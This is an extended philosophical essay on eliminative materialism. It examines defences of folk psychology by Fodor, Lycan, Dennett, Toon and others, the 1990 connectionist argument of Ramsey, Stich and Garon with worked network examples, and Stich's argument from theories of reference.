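In 1987 Fodor described an ordinary phone call. A stranger in Arizona asks him to give a lecture there next Tuesday, and Fodor, in New York, says yes and names his flight. From these few words, the stranger can predict where Fodor will be several days later, about two thousand miles away. No neuroscientist could do as well by examining Fodor's brain. Fodor and others, including Patricia Kitcher in 1984, argued that the best explanation of such success is that folk psychology is roughly true and people really have beliefs.

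The Churchlands answered that false theories can look very successful to people who have no alternative. Such people overlook the failures or dismiss them as unimportant, as supporters of phlogiston and vital spirit did. Some false theories have also been successful by any standard. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets for well over a thousand years using circles that do not exist. Laplace used the theory that heat is a fluid, caloric, to correct Newton's underestimate of the speed of sound.

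The planets are not a close parallel to Fodor's phone call, because Ptolemy's followers were predicting the repeating movements of a few bodies and could adjust the circles to fit past observations. The stranger had never met Fodor, and would just as easily have made a different prediction if Fodor had named a different flight. Laplace's success is harder to dismiss because he had not adjusted the theory to get the right answer. But his calculation did not require heat to be a fluid, and defenders of the inference from success to truth usually reply that he succeeded because of the parts of the theory that physicists later kept, such as the claim that sudden compression warms air.

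Applying the same test to folk psychology means asking which of its claims the stranger needed for his prediction. He needed Fodor to be in some state that depended on what the two men had said, lasted until Tuesday and then guided what Fodor did. The state did not have to be a sentence in the head, or separate from everything else Fodor knew. Predictive success is therefore strong evidence that people have states that carry information and guide action in roughly the way beliefs do, but much weaker evidence for any particular account of those states. An eliminativist could still refuse to call them beliefs, but would have to identify a requirement of the concept of belief that they do not meet.

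The stranger may instead have succeeded by putting himself in Fodor's place. Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman developed this idea into the simulation theory, which holds that people predict what others will do by using their own decision-making as a model. On this theory, the stranger pretends to have Fodor's beliefs and desires and sees what he would decide, without acting on the decision. Three-year-olds often assume that other people know whatever they themselves know, as one would expect if they were using their own minds as a model. Defenders of the theory-theory reply that children's understanding of belief develops in stages, much as a theory would, and that children seem to attribute beliefs to themselves in the same way as to others.

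Even if people predict one another without a theory that could turn out to be false, their concept of belief could still be mistaken, as Ramsey points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia. The decision-making system might run on states quite unlike beliefs and desires, which people misdescribe when they think about them. The simulation theory also weakens the argument from success. A person who knows nothing about how vision works can predict that a friend will fall for an optical illusion by looking at it first. The prediction comes true because the two have similar eyes and brains. Similarly, the stranger might predict Fodor's movements correctly because their minds are alike, even if both are wrong about what minds contain.

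### Granny's beer

William Lycan, whose views about reference later mattered to Stich, offered a defence that doesn't depend on prediction. He borrowed it from G. E. Moore, who had argued against idealists, philosophers who deny that there are material objects. Moore reasoned that if they were right, he had no hands, but he had seen and felt his hands countless times. The idealists' arguments relied on abstract premises, such as J. M. E. McTaggart's claim that every existing thing has parts that are themselves substances. Moore was far more certain of his hands than of any such premise, so he concluded that at least one of them was false, even if he couldn't tell which.

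Moore's method relies on the fact that a valid argument shows only that its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Someone who finds the conclusion incredible can therefore reject a premise, and the sensible choice is to give up whichever claim is least plausible. Lycan applies this to the claim that Granny wants a beer and believes there is one under the sofa. The claim is false if there are no beliefs or desires, but he argues that it is more plausible than the philosophical premises of any argument for eliminativism.

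An eliminativist will object that the premises come from neuroscience and psychology. Lycan accepts that some of them do, and that scientists can overturn common sense, as when they showed that the earth moves and that a granite boulder is mostly empty space. But findings about the brain do not by themselves imply that nobody has ever believed anything. An eliminativist also needs a principle that connects the findings to that conclusion. Lycan regards any such principle as philosophy, and thinks philosophical intuitions "can only throw spitballs" at common sense.

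The philosopher Ann Wilbur MacKenzie suggested a way round this. Some linguists think they can discover by observation what words imply. Suppose they found that "Granny believes there is a beer under the sofa" implies "Granny's brain has a live turtle in it". Since no brain contains a turtle, it would follow from science alone that Granny has no such belief.

Lycan doubts that linguists can discover implications in this way, but he argues that eliminativists would have a problem even if they could, because the more open a claim is to scientific refutation, the less plausible it is that talk of belief implies it. "Granny believes it" might well imply "other things being equal, Granny is disposed to say it", but it is hard to imagine a scientist showing that nobody has such dispositions. A scientist has a better chance of refuting "some state of Granny's brain has this content", but the meaning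 of "believes" doesn't include anything about brains.

But certainty about Granny could have another source. Wright (2002), in *What could antirealism about ordinary psychology possibly be?*, considers the reply that people learn to say what they think and want without hesitation, and that what they say mostly makes sense of their behaviour. Their beliefs would then seem self-evident to them even if the words described reality badly, as they might to Jones's neighbours in Sellars's story.

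Lycan is right that eliminativists need a connecting principle that Churchland's and Stich's arguments lack, a rule about how wrong people can be about something before it follows that the thing does not exist. But scientists needed a principle of this kind to conclude that there are no demons, and nobody thinks they should have waited for philosophers to prove it. Lycan replies that belief in demons or alchemy was never common sense as Moore meant it, because it was not the kind of belief every normal person holds every day. But people everywhere once held every day that the sun travels across the sky, and astronomers still corrected them, so even a universal belief can be open to revision.

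Lycan also claims that particular statements about belief "always will be" more plausible than the philosophical premises against them. This is hard to know in advance. If neuroscientists found the complete split between talking and acting that Stich had imagined, many people would be less sure that Granny had believed there was a beer under the sofa, even if they could not state the principle that had changed their minds. For now, his argument is a good reason to be confident that beliefs exist, but not to ignore what neuroscientists might find.

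Lycan allows for something like this when he discusses the boulder. Physicists showed that it isn't solid in one sense, since it is mostly empty space, though it is obviously still solid in the sense that it is hard and nobody can push a hand through it. He suggests that scientists might one day force people to distinguish a superficial sense of "believe" from a more demanding one, but he thinks no eliminativist has yet given a good reason to do so. If the everyday certainties concern only the superficial sense, then much depends on how little that sense requires.

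### Dennett's patterns

Daniel Dennett thought that having beliefs required nothing in particular inside the head. A person playing chess against a computer can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, without knowing anything about its circuits. Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. On his account, having beliefs means behaving in ways that others can predict well enough by attributing beliefs. Philosophers call this view interpretationism.

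Dennett thought beliefs were real in the way that centres of gravity are. Nobody could find a chair's centre of gravity by taking the chair apart, but the centre has a definite location, and the chair will fall over if the centre is in the wrong place. Dennett called both "abstracta". On his view, a neuroscientist who fails to find beliefs in the brain has not shown that they don't exist. He therefore thought it "rather curious" to try to refute folk psychology by showing that Fodor was wrong about inner sentences.

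Eliminativists have a good answer to a weaker form of this defence, in which beliefs are supposed to be safe simply because people don't use the concept of belief as a scientific theory. Ramsey points out that cherubs don't belong to a scientific theory either, which is no reason to think there might be cherubs. But Dennett claims that human behaviour meets every requirement of the concept of belief, so his opponents have to show that the concept requires more than he allows.

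Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up what to say next. It would talk as intelligently as a person, but many people who know how it works are unwilling to say that it understands or believes anything. A defender of Dennett can reply that no one could build the machine, because the list would have more entries than there are atoms in the visible universe, and that reactions to impossible machines are a poor guide to the everyday concept of belief. This weakens the example, but the reactions still suggest that people care how a creature produces its behaviour as well as how predictable it is, which also matters for language models.

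### Belief as a useful fiction

Adam Toon also thinks that talk of belief picks out patterns of behaviour, but by means of a fiction. He calls this view mental fictionalism in *Mind as Metaphor* (2023). A podcast about the book gives the example of John, who is looking for the watering can. Someone who says that John thinks the plant needs water is usually taken to be describing a state inside him, but Toon thinks there are no such inner representations. On his view, people talk as if John had something like speech or writing inside him, and this metaphor helps them make sense of what he does. In *Defending mental fictionalism* (2025), Toon places his view between behaviourism, which he thinks overlooks the metaphor, and what he calls Cartesianism, which he thinks takes it too seriously.

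Treating talk of belief as metaphor protects it from neuroscience, because nobody can refute a metaphor by examining the brain, just as a cardiologist cannot show that a jilted lover was wrong to speak of a broken heart. But this protection requires giving up the claim that beliefs exist as inner states, which makes it an odd defence of belief.

Ramsey objects that people don't seem to be pretending. He imagines a lawyer who argues that her client could not have acted on the beliefs and desires the prosecution described, because such states are not real and never cause behaviour. The court would think this absurd, though on Toon's view it should not. A fictionalist might answer that people can pretend without realising it. Joyce suggests that this may happen when someone talks about a thing every day but would deny that it exists if asked seriously enough. The courtroom is a good test of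 this answer, because few occasions are more serious, and juries there still convict people on the basis of claims about their intentions rather than dismissing those claims as make-believe.

Fictionalists can avoid the objection by recommending a way to talk about beliefs instead of describing how people already talk. On this version, which Joyce calls revolutionary fictionalism, people mean what they say about beliefs, and what they say is false, but they should keep saying it as a useful fiction, as an atheist might go on singing hymns.

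Both versions of fictionalism face a difficulty that eliminativism does not. Eliminativists can say that the thesis "There are no beliefs" makes no use of belief, whatever their critics think about asserting it. But fictionalists say that people pretend, or ought to pretend, and pretending seems to require thinking about things one knows to be unreal. Toon tries to explain pretence as a social practice with rules, but Ramsey doubts that an account of behaviour alone can distinguish a metaphor from a literal statement. Joyce considers a different answer. The women once accused of witchcraft may have had something in common, such as threatening the men in power, although none of them was a witch. Similarly, a distinctive brain state may lie behind what people call pretending or believing, although it doesn't deserve either name. Fictionalists would then have to explain why it doesn't, and they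 need the eliminativists' arguments to do so.

*Mental fictionalism and the dangers of Cartesian apologia*, a reply to Toon, draws on history and anthropology to make another objection. It argues that people talked about the states now called "mental" long before they had a concept of the mind, and that in many places they still do so without one. If so, talk of belief does not depend on the metaphor of an inner world, and exposing the metaphor as a fiction need not affect it. Other philosophers have looked for a less radical position. Krzysztof Posłajko calls his approach in *Unreal Beliefs* (2024) anti-realist, but he maintains that beliefs exist, as Kalis notes in a discussion of the book.

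### How little folk psychology may require

Terence Horgan and George Graham (1991) and Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit (1990) also argued that folk psychology requires much less than eliminativists suppose, but they did not treat belief as a fiction. They accepted that folk psychology is a theory and could be false. But on their reading, it implies so little about how the brain works that it is compatible with almost anything neuroscientists are likely to find, which makes eliminativism possible but improbable.

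In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan supports the claim about the brain by looking for evidence that common sense takes any view of the mind's internal design. He finds none in the ordinary concept of a thinker, because people count a person or an animal as thinking if it seems to weigh its options and choose, and they neither know nor care how it does so. He finds none in introspection either. When he observes his own spontaneous thinking, he notices loose associations and half-formed ideas, which become orderly only when he puts them into words.

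Bogdan concludes that eliminativists face a dilemma. If folk psychology requires only that something in the brain makes it possible for people to have beliefs, as pieces of paper make it possible to exchange money, then no likely discovery would refute it. If eliminativists attribute a stronger requirement to folk psychology, scientists might refute that requirement, but the eliminativists will have misdescribed what ordinary people think.

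The most promising defence sets weak requirements for having beliefs. It explains how people could be right about one another's beliefs for thousands of years while knowing nothing about neurons. It also fits the evidence from people's success in predicting behaviour, which supports the existence of states that guide action but reveals little about their form. However, it is difficult to keep the requirements weak while still allowing beliefs to explain what people do.

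Someone who says that Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to abolish slavery, and not because he thought it would weaken the Confederacy, seems to be saying which of two states caused the action. A defender of the sparse reading can often translate this into a claim about what Lincoln would have done in other circumstances, such as whether he would still have signed if he had expected no military advantage. But if he had both motives, and either would have been enough, he would have signed with only one of them, whichever one actually moved him. The translation then no longer separates the two explanations, yet many people would still think that one of them could be right and the other wrong. If they are correct, folk psychology requires the two states to be distinct enough inside the head for one to cause an action while the other does not.

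## The argument from neural networks, 1990

In 1983 Stich said he would deny that beliefs exist if, for example, people turned out not to store them as separate items. Within a few years researchers were training neural networks that seemed to store information, but not as separate items. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that if human memory works like these networks, there are no beliefs.

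Ramsey and colleagues defended only the conditional claim that if the networks are good models of human memory, then there are no beliefs. They thought it was too early to say whether the networks were good models, and they offered no argument that beliefs don't exist. Someone who is confident about the networks can conclude that there are no beliefs, while someone who finds that conclusion absurd can reject the networks as models of human memory. Ramsey and colleagues expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to reject them.

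The argument's first premise is that, according to folk psychology, beliefs are separate inner states. Its second is that the networks contain no such states.

### Alice and Inspector Clouseau

According to Ramsey and colleagues, folk psychology treats beliefs as separable inner states with content, each able to cause inferences and actions. They called this cluster of claims propositional modularity.

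Beliefs seem separable because people can gain or lose them one at a time. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and having forgotten nothing else. He could not have had this belief without knowing something about cars, keys and refrigerators, but given that background, the belief can come and go alone. (This needs a small correction, which Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, supplies. A man who forgets that he unplugged the phone also forgets that nobody can phone him, so beliefs may come and go in small groups.)

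Beliefs and desires also seem to act separately. Alice wanted to send some e-mail and believed she could do it from her office. She also wanted to talk to her research assistant and believed he would be there. She went to the office. On the common-sense view, only the desire to see her assistant may have moved her, even though the desire to send e-mail would have been enough if he had been away. The reverse may also be true, or both desires may have moved her. Which of these happened is a question of fact.

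Inspector Clouseau's case is similar but concerns an inference. The butler says that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. Ramsey and colleagues say that, on the common-sense view, there is a fact about which of these happened, as in Alice's case.

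### A memory with removable parts

Before neural networks, nearly all psychological models of memory fitted this picture. In the kind of semantic network that Allan Collins and Ross Quillian described in 1972, every stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. The node for "cats have paws" is linked to the concepts of cats and paws. When someone asks the system a question, activation spreads along the links until it reaches an answer.

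In a semantic network, a researcher can delete the node for one proposition without changing the rest, much as Henry forgot about his keys. The researcher can also tell which propositions took part in a search, because activation reaches some nodes and not others. If Clouseau's memory were such a network, we could find out whether he relied on the proposition about the hotel or the one about the train by checking which node activation had reached.

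Psychologists who use such models also treat people with the same memory as a natural kind, a group whose members are alike in ways that support predictions. If an experimenter tells people that the policeman arrested the hippie, psychologists can use the model to predict how likely they are to remember it, however much they differ otherwise.

### Networks A and B

The argument applies only to neural networks that meet three conditions. They must have distributed storage, in which every item of information is spread over the same connections. Their hidden units, the ones between input and output, must not stand for anything as easy to name as fur or dogs. Researchers must also propose them as rivals to models such as the semantic network. If a neural network were only the hardware on which a semantic network ran, the semantic network's separate nodes would still exist at a higher level, and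 some of them could be beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues built a small example, Network A, with 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights. Each hidden unit and the output unit also has a bias, a fixed number added to its input. The 68 weights and 5 biases make 73 numbers, which store everything the network has learned.

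Each proposition was a string of sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. These are some of the codes:

| Animal or feature | Code |
|---|---|
| Dogs | 11000011 |
| Cats | 11001100 |
| Fish | 11110000 |
| Fur | 00001111 |
| Legs | 00111100 |
| Gills | 00000011 |

"Dogs have fur" was encoded as 11000011 00001111. The training set contained ten true propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills" and "Fish have fleas". An output close to 1 meant "true" and one close to 0 meant "false". Training used backpropagation, which compares the output with the correct answer and works backwards through the network, changing each weight a little to reduce the error. Training stopped when the network consistently gave more than 0.9 for every true proposition and less than 0.1 for every false one.

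The trained network could also correctly classify some propositions that were not in its training set, such as "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the extra proposition would have added one node. But they found that the differences between the two trained networks were "many and widespread", and they could not systematically match those differences to the added proposition.

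William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon concluded that no part of Network A, a small network they had trained to judge propositions true or false, is a belief that dogs have fur. Many of the network's weights and hidden units take part whenever it classifies that proposition, and each of them also helps to store other propositions. On their view, it makes no sense to ask whether one particular stored proposition contributed to the answer. They contrasted this with an example in which Inspector Clouseau could infer that a butler is lying either from his belief that the village hotel is closed or from his belief that the morning train is not running. If Clouseau's memory works like Network A, there is no fact about which belief he relied on.

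The comparison of A and B is weaker evidence than it looks. If the two networks started from different random weights, as separately trained networks often do, many of the differences would have appeared even without a new proposition. Network A could also be taught that fish have eggs through a much smaller change. The code for eggs, 11001000, is the only feature code that starts with 11, and the two input units for those digits were off for all sixteen original propositions. Adjusting only the four weights from one of these units to the hidden units could make the hidden units respond exactly as they do to "Fish have gills", without affecting how the network treats the original propositions. This method needs an unused input, so it would not work for a new combination of familiar animals and features, but it still shows that widespread differences between two trained networks do not prove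 that a widespread change was necessary.

Critics also doubted that anything like Network A could be a serious model of memory. Dennett and others thought such networks could not grow to hold thousands of propositions, though language models have since done so. Some critics pointed out that Henry can learn where his keys are from being told once, whereas Network A would need retraining. Ramsey and colleagues replied that their conditional would be true even if the networks were bad models, because in standard logic any conditional with a false "if" part is true. That is correct, but a conditional that is true only for this reason gives no grounds to doubt that beliefs exist.

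### Distributed storage by hand

Distributed storage is easier to see in a network with four weights and no hidden units. Suppose each of its four inputs is either 1 or −1, and all the weights start at 0. We teach the network that a proposition is true by adding the proposition's code to the weights, number by number, and that it is false by subtracting the code. The table gives some invented codes and the weights after each lesson.

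| Proposition | Code | Truth | Weights after the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 1, 1, 1, 1 | true | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Fish have fins | 1, −1, 1, −1 | true | 2, 0, 2, 0 |
| Dogs have fins | 1, 1, −1, −1 | false | 1, −1, 3, 1 |
| Fish have gills | 1, −1, −1, 1 | true | 2, −2, 2, 2 |

We test a proposition by multiplying each number in its code by the matching weight and adding up the results. A positive total means "true" and a negative total means "false". Before the lesson about gills, "Dogs have fur" gives 1 − 1 + 3 + 1 = 4, and "Dogs have fins" gives 1 − 1 − 3 − 1 = −4. "Fish have gills" gives 1 + 1 − 3 + 1 = 0, which means neither. The lesson about gills changes all four weights, and the total for "Fish have gills" becomes 2 + 2 − 2 + 2 = 4. The total for "Dogs have fur" is still 4, but the sum is now 2 − 2 + 2 + 2.

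Storage in this network is distributed, because all four propositions are spread over the same four weights. Yet we can make the network forget that fish have gills, and nothing else, by subtracting that proposition's code from the weights. We can also work out which lesson produced an answer. When we ask about "Dogs have fur", the lesson about dogs and fur contributes 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 to the total. The lesson about fish and fins contributes 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the other two lessons also contribute 0, so only one stored proposition affected the answer.

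This works because the output is a simple sum and the codes do not interfere with each other. If we multiply any two codes together, number by number, the products add up to 0. Network A's codes overlap, and its hidden units do more than add, so its outputs do not divide up as neatly. But the overlap also helps to explain how Network A could classify "Cats have legs" without being trained on it, since cats and dogs share several features in the training set. The four-weight network stored no information about gills until it was trained on them.

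### Whether shared weights can hold separate beliefs

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, attacked the premise about networks in a similar way. They took the 1990 argument to assume that if the units and connections that store one item are active, everything else stored in them is active too. They presented their own network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple network with distributed storage, in which a researcher can add or delete a single representation.

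A defender of the 1990 argument could answer that such examples work only because they keep the stored items from interfering with each other, which makes the items separate in everything but location. That may be true of the four-weight network, but folk psychology doesn't say where beliefs are located, so this kind of separateness is enough for the cases of Henry and Clouseau. Forster and Saidel's objection therefore refutes the claim that distributed storage by itself rules out separate beliefs, though it doesn't show that every network with distributed storage has them.

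A word processor may scatter parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, so that nobody could find the sentence by looking, yet the computer can delete it without affecting any other. Ramsey and colleagues had admitted that Network A might contain a similar hidden code, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought critics had to show that such a code was likely, not just possible. Researchers have since looked for separately stored facts in language models, where the question can be tested.

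Other critics, including Garrison Cottrell, suggested that the belief is the pattern of activity in the network's hidden units. When Network A classifies "Dogs have fur", for example, its four hidden units have activities of 21, 75, 73 and 12. These define a point in a four-dimensional space, like the points the Churchlands used to represent colours. Ramsey and colleagues replied, rightly, that lasting beliefs can't be patterns of activity, because these patterns disappear when the network processes something else. A network also has only one such pattern at a time, but people have many beliefs at once.

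Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested that a belief might instead be the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Network A is disposed to produce the pattern for "Dogs have fur" even when idle, just as a sugar cube is disposed to dissolve even when dry. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that dispositions last long enough, but objected that all of Network A's dispositions depend on the same weights, so one can't be active in an inference while another is not. Their objection relies on the assumption that nobody can separate the contributions of different items to shared weights, which Forster and Saidel attacked.

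Egan adds that defenders of inner sentences need dispositions too, because people have far too many beliefs to store a sentence for each. Most readers believe that no American president has been a kangaroo, but few can have stored that sentence before now. Fodor's solution was that people store some beliefs and are disposed to derive the rest when they need them. If dispositions could not be beliefs, most of what we ordinarily call beliefs would not be beliefs, even if Fodor were right about how people think.

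### Clark's test

Clark agreed with Ramsey and colleagues that there must be a way to say which belief caused an action, but he thought this did not require finding a separate state for each belief. As Stich explains in *Do True Believers Exist?*, Clark proposed that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Suppose a man sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number. His belief that there had been a crash was a cause because he would not have dialled without it, whereas he would have dialled even without believing that cats have fur, so that belief was not a cause. Clark thought this test would work no matter how "inextricably mushy" the storage of beliefs was.

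Stich replied with the case of Clouseau. Suppose that Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. Without it, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The belief about the train then fails Clark's test, even though it was the cause. The case is not unusual, since people often have several beliefs that would each lead them to the same conclusion.

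Stich is right about the simple test, but the same difficulty affects causes of every kind. If one stone breaks a window just before another would have hit it, the window would have broken even without the first stone. People identify the cause by tracing the stones' paths. Clark could likewise trace how Clouseau reached his conclusion. Without the belief about the train, Clouseau would perhaps have gone through a different series of patterns, or taken a moment longer. Network A is a poor guide to whether this would work, because it classifies a proposition in a single pass and doesn't infer one proposition from another. Modeling Clouseau's inference requires a network that does, and the 1990 paper did not provide one.

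### Do people who believe the same thing have anything in common?

Ramsey and colleagues had another argument, which Fodor had suggested to them. Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, as would indefinitely many other networks trained on slightly different lists. They argued that these networks have nothing in common that a researcher could describe in terms of weights and units and use to make predictions, and called them a "chaotically disjunctive set". Folk psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural kind, but a psychology based on such networks would not.

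In *Beyond Eliminativism*, Clark replies that a good higher-level description can group together physically very different mechanisms, and that talk of belief may do this. Some evidence also suggests that networks with different weights are more alike than they seem. In Laakso and Cottrell's experiments with colours, networks that started from different random weights and had different numbers of hidden units still arranged the colours in much the same way. This arrangement is a feature of the networks themselves, though comparing their weights one by one does not reveal it.

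Even if this argument about kinds were sound, it would not support eliminativism. If people who believe that dogs have fur are as varied a group as weeds, scientists may have no use for the category. That would dissolve the kind, but people who believe that dogs have fur would still exist.

### What common sense is committed to

The premise about folk psychology has drawn as much criticism as the premise about networks. In *Two Contrasts*, a commentary on the 1990 paper and related work, Dennett (1991) agreed that any particular part of folk psychology might be overthrown, but he thought it was mainly a craft, not a theory. *Dennett's Response to Eliminativism*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Hong Kong, illustrates this with a spilled drink. People jump back when water runs towards the edge of a table, but not when the table has a lip that will stop it. This skill is quick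 and usually reliable, though it fails with siphons. If having beliefs is a matter of behaving predictably, as Dennett thought, no discovery about how memory is stored could show that people have none. But Alice's two desires then raise the same difficulty as Lincoln's two motives, since either would have produced the same behaviour.

Egan tried to avoid this problem. She accepted that beliefs are inner causes of behaviour, and even that folk psychology is committed to "something like" propositional modularity, but she argued that this is a claim about how beliefs behave and implies nothing about how the brain or a network produces them. Children can competently attribute beliefs by the age of six or seven, and there is no evidence that they have any opinion about whether the underlying states are separate. Adults mostly agree about what other people believe, though they know very little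 about what beliefs are made of.

On Egan's account, folk psychology could still be false. Martians might move a robot's limbs and mouth by remote control so that it behaved exactly like a person. No beliefs of its own would cause its behaviour, and if most people were like that robot, most explanations by belief would be wrong. Egan thought only something this fantastic would clearly refute folk psychology.

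She also argued that something can be a separate cause in one science without matching any separate part in a more basic one. Her example was the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which she thought would correspond to nothing significant in biochemistry. This was an unlucky choice, because in the 1950s biochemists had traced the disease to a change in a single amino acid. A radio aerial is a better example. Every station in range affects the same current in the aerial, but a listener who tunes in to the news hears the news and not the football. The two stations are separate causes, though no part of the aerial corresponds to either.

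The aerial also suggests a limit to Egan's defence, since a radio can separate the stations by frequency. If nothing inside Clouseau distinguished relying on the train from relying on the hotel, two men could be exactly alike inside while one relied on the train and the other on the hotel, which is hard to believe. So folk psychology does seem to require some inner difference between the two cases, but the difference could be untidy and spread over the whole network. This is much weaker than requiring the separate nodes of a semantic network, and Ramsey and colleagues did not show that distributed storage fails to meet it.

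Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, also argues for a weaker requirement. He says a belief can explain an action only against a large background of other beliefs, desires and skills, so beliefs are only moderately separate. Ramsey and colleagues could accept most of this, since they had already said that Henry needs to know about cars and refrigerators. More usefully, Corbí suggests that activity in a network may be divided between stored items to different degrees. Whether Clouseau relied on his belief about the train would then sometimes be a matter of degree.

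Clark eventually moved closer to Dennett. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, reports that Clark came to deny that folk psychology must treat beliefs as straightforward causes. Clark also held that a creature grasps a concept only if it can judge that it has misapplied the concept and sometimes has conscious experiences that involve it. Stich replied that his cat could surely not make such judgments, and that many members of his family would vigorously deny that the cat had no beliefs. But he admitted that he, like Clark, was wrongly trying to settle from an armchair what ordinary people think. Psychologists had found surprising errors in people's everyday understanding of physics, and he thought only similar research could reveal what folk psychology is committed to.

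Even if both premises of the 1990 argument were true, it would follow only that folk psychology is wrong about how people store what they know, not that there are no beliefs. The astronomers who corrected Ptolemy's many errors did not conclude that there were no planets. Ramsey and colleagues said that philosophers had no good general rule for telling cases like this from the case of caloric, the non-existent heat fluid. They proposed asking whether the things in the new theory are "deeply and fundamentally different" from those in the old one, and acknowledged that the answer was "bound to be a judgment call".

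Ramsey, Stich and Garon judged that Network A differs from folk psychology as deeply as the motion of molecules differs from caloric, the fluid once thought to be heat. But Network A stores information about dogs and uses it to answer questions about them, which is a large part of what people expect of beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey took a more radical view in 2007, arguing that networks like this contain no inner representations at all. If so, they lack content as well as separate states, and the comparison with caloric is more plausible. If they lack only separate states, it is at least as reasonable to conclude that people have beliefs but were wrong about how they store them.

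## Stich's argument that eliminativism may be neither true nor false, 1991

In 1990 Stich and his co-authors admitted that they had no good rule for deciding when the entities of a false theory exist. By 1991, when he published *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich suspected that no such rule existed. He argued that "There are no beliefs" is very likely neither true nor false, and that it would hardly matter if it were true, but he did not conclude that beliefs exist.

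### The missing premise

For readers uneasy about treating beliefs as things, Stich restated eliminativism as the claim that the phrase "believes that p" is never true of anyone. The extension of a phrase is the set of things it is true of. The extension of "is a sheep" contains every past, present and future sheep. The extension of "is a unicorn" is empty, and eliminativists claim that the extension of "believes that p" is too.

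Stich had long assumed that if folk psychology was seriously mistaken, there were no beliefs. The example of light shows that this does not follow, and Stich later credited Lycan with pointing out that the argument needs another premise. That premise has to specify what "belief" refers to if much of what people say about beliefs is false, so it has to come from a theory of reference, an account of what connects words to the things they are about.

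### Reference by description

According to the description theory of reference, a term in a theory refers to whatever fits most of the theory's claims about it. Eighteenth-century chemists held that everything that can burn contains phlogiston, that phlogiston escapes during burning, and that metals lose it when they rust. No substance fits this description, so "phlogiston" refers to nothing. The same reasoning would let eliminativists infer directly from the errors of folk psychology that beliefs do not exist, and Stich thought many of them relied on it without saying so.

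On a simple version of the theory, a term refers only to things that fit all, or almost all, of what people say using it. Nobody expected folk psychology to be right about everything, so eliminativism may well be true, but only trivially. Every theory that scientists now accept probably contains a few errors too, so by the same reasoning nothing they believe in exists. Stich called this view "pan-eliminativism" and thought it quite mad. In *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?* (1992), he added that if every difference between theories were a difference in subject, theorists could hardly ever disagree. A physicist who thinks electrons have parts and one who thinks they don't would be talking about different things, so they wouldn't be disagreeing.

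Pinder (2016), in *Folk Semantic Intuitions, Arguments from Reference and Eliminative Materialism*, points out that Paul Churchland's argument requires only that nothing in people comes close enough to fitting folk psychology. David Lewis had also allowed for near fits. This allows for small errors in folk psychology, but it leaves open how close the fit must be.

Suppose folk psychology makes ten claims about beliefs, and seven of them are true of some brain state. Beliefs exist if a state has to fit only six claims to be a belief, but not if it has to fit nine. The description theory gives no reason to choose one threshold over the other, and no rule for counting claims. Someone could split "beliefs cause actions" into separate claims about speaking, moving and planning, and so change the count without learning anything new about the brain.

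### Reference by history

In the early 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed a rival account, the causal-historical theory of reference. It holds that a term refers to whatever stands at the start of the right causal chain of use, even if its users' theory of that thing is badly wrong. Someone introduces a word for a thing, others learn the word from them, and so on down to the present.

Stich explains the difference with the biblical story of Jonah, who survived for three days inside a great fish. Suppose that somebody in biblical times really did this, but that the story grew out of increasingly tall tales about another man, whose life was less exciting. On the description theory, "Jonah" refers to the man in the fish, because he fits the story, while on the causal-historical theory it refers to the man people told tales about. Philosophers generally find the causal-historical answer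 more natural.

Putnam applied the idea to kinds of thing. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose rivers and lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. He thought that "water", as people on Earth use it, refers only to H₂O, even when the speaker knows no chemistry and would describe both liquids in the same words. If he is right, people can refer to a kind of thing even if they know very little about it and many of their beliefs about it are false.

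In 1988 Lycan proposed that "belief" works like "water". In a passage Stich quotes, Lycan says the word "points dimly toward a natural kind" which only a mature psychology will reveal. He expected beliefs to be inner states of some sort that carry information, but thought they might have only a few of the properties that common sense gives them. He was willing to give up large parts of folk psychology and still consider himself to be talking about belief. Someone who agreed with Lycan, and then learned that human memory works like Network A, could say that people do have beliefs but were wrong to think of them as separate states.

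Ramsey, Stich and Garon objected in a footnote to their 1990 paper that Lycan's view has the opposite fault to the simple description theory, because it is hard to see how any discovery could show that beliefs don't exist. On that view, perhaps even phlogiston exists and is the substance now called oxygen, about which early chemists were "just wrong about a lot of things". By 1992 Stich was saying that eliminativism is trivially true on the description theory and trivially false on the causal-historical one.

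This exaggerates the problem with Lycan's view. Oxygen is a strange candidate for phlogiston, because burning things take in oxygen, whereas chemists thought they gave off phlogiston. In 1993 Philip Kitcher made a more careful suggestion, which Cohnitz (2007) describes in *What is Wrong with Arguments from Reference?* Chemists who believed in phlogiston used the name "dephlogisticated air" for a gas in which things burn unusually well. Kitcher argued that they were sometimes referring to oxygen and saying true things about it, although their theory was false.

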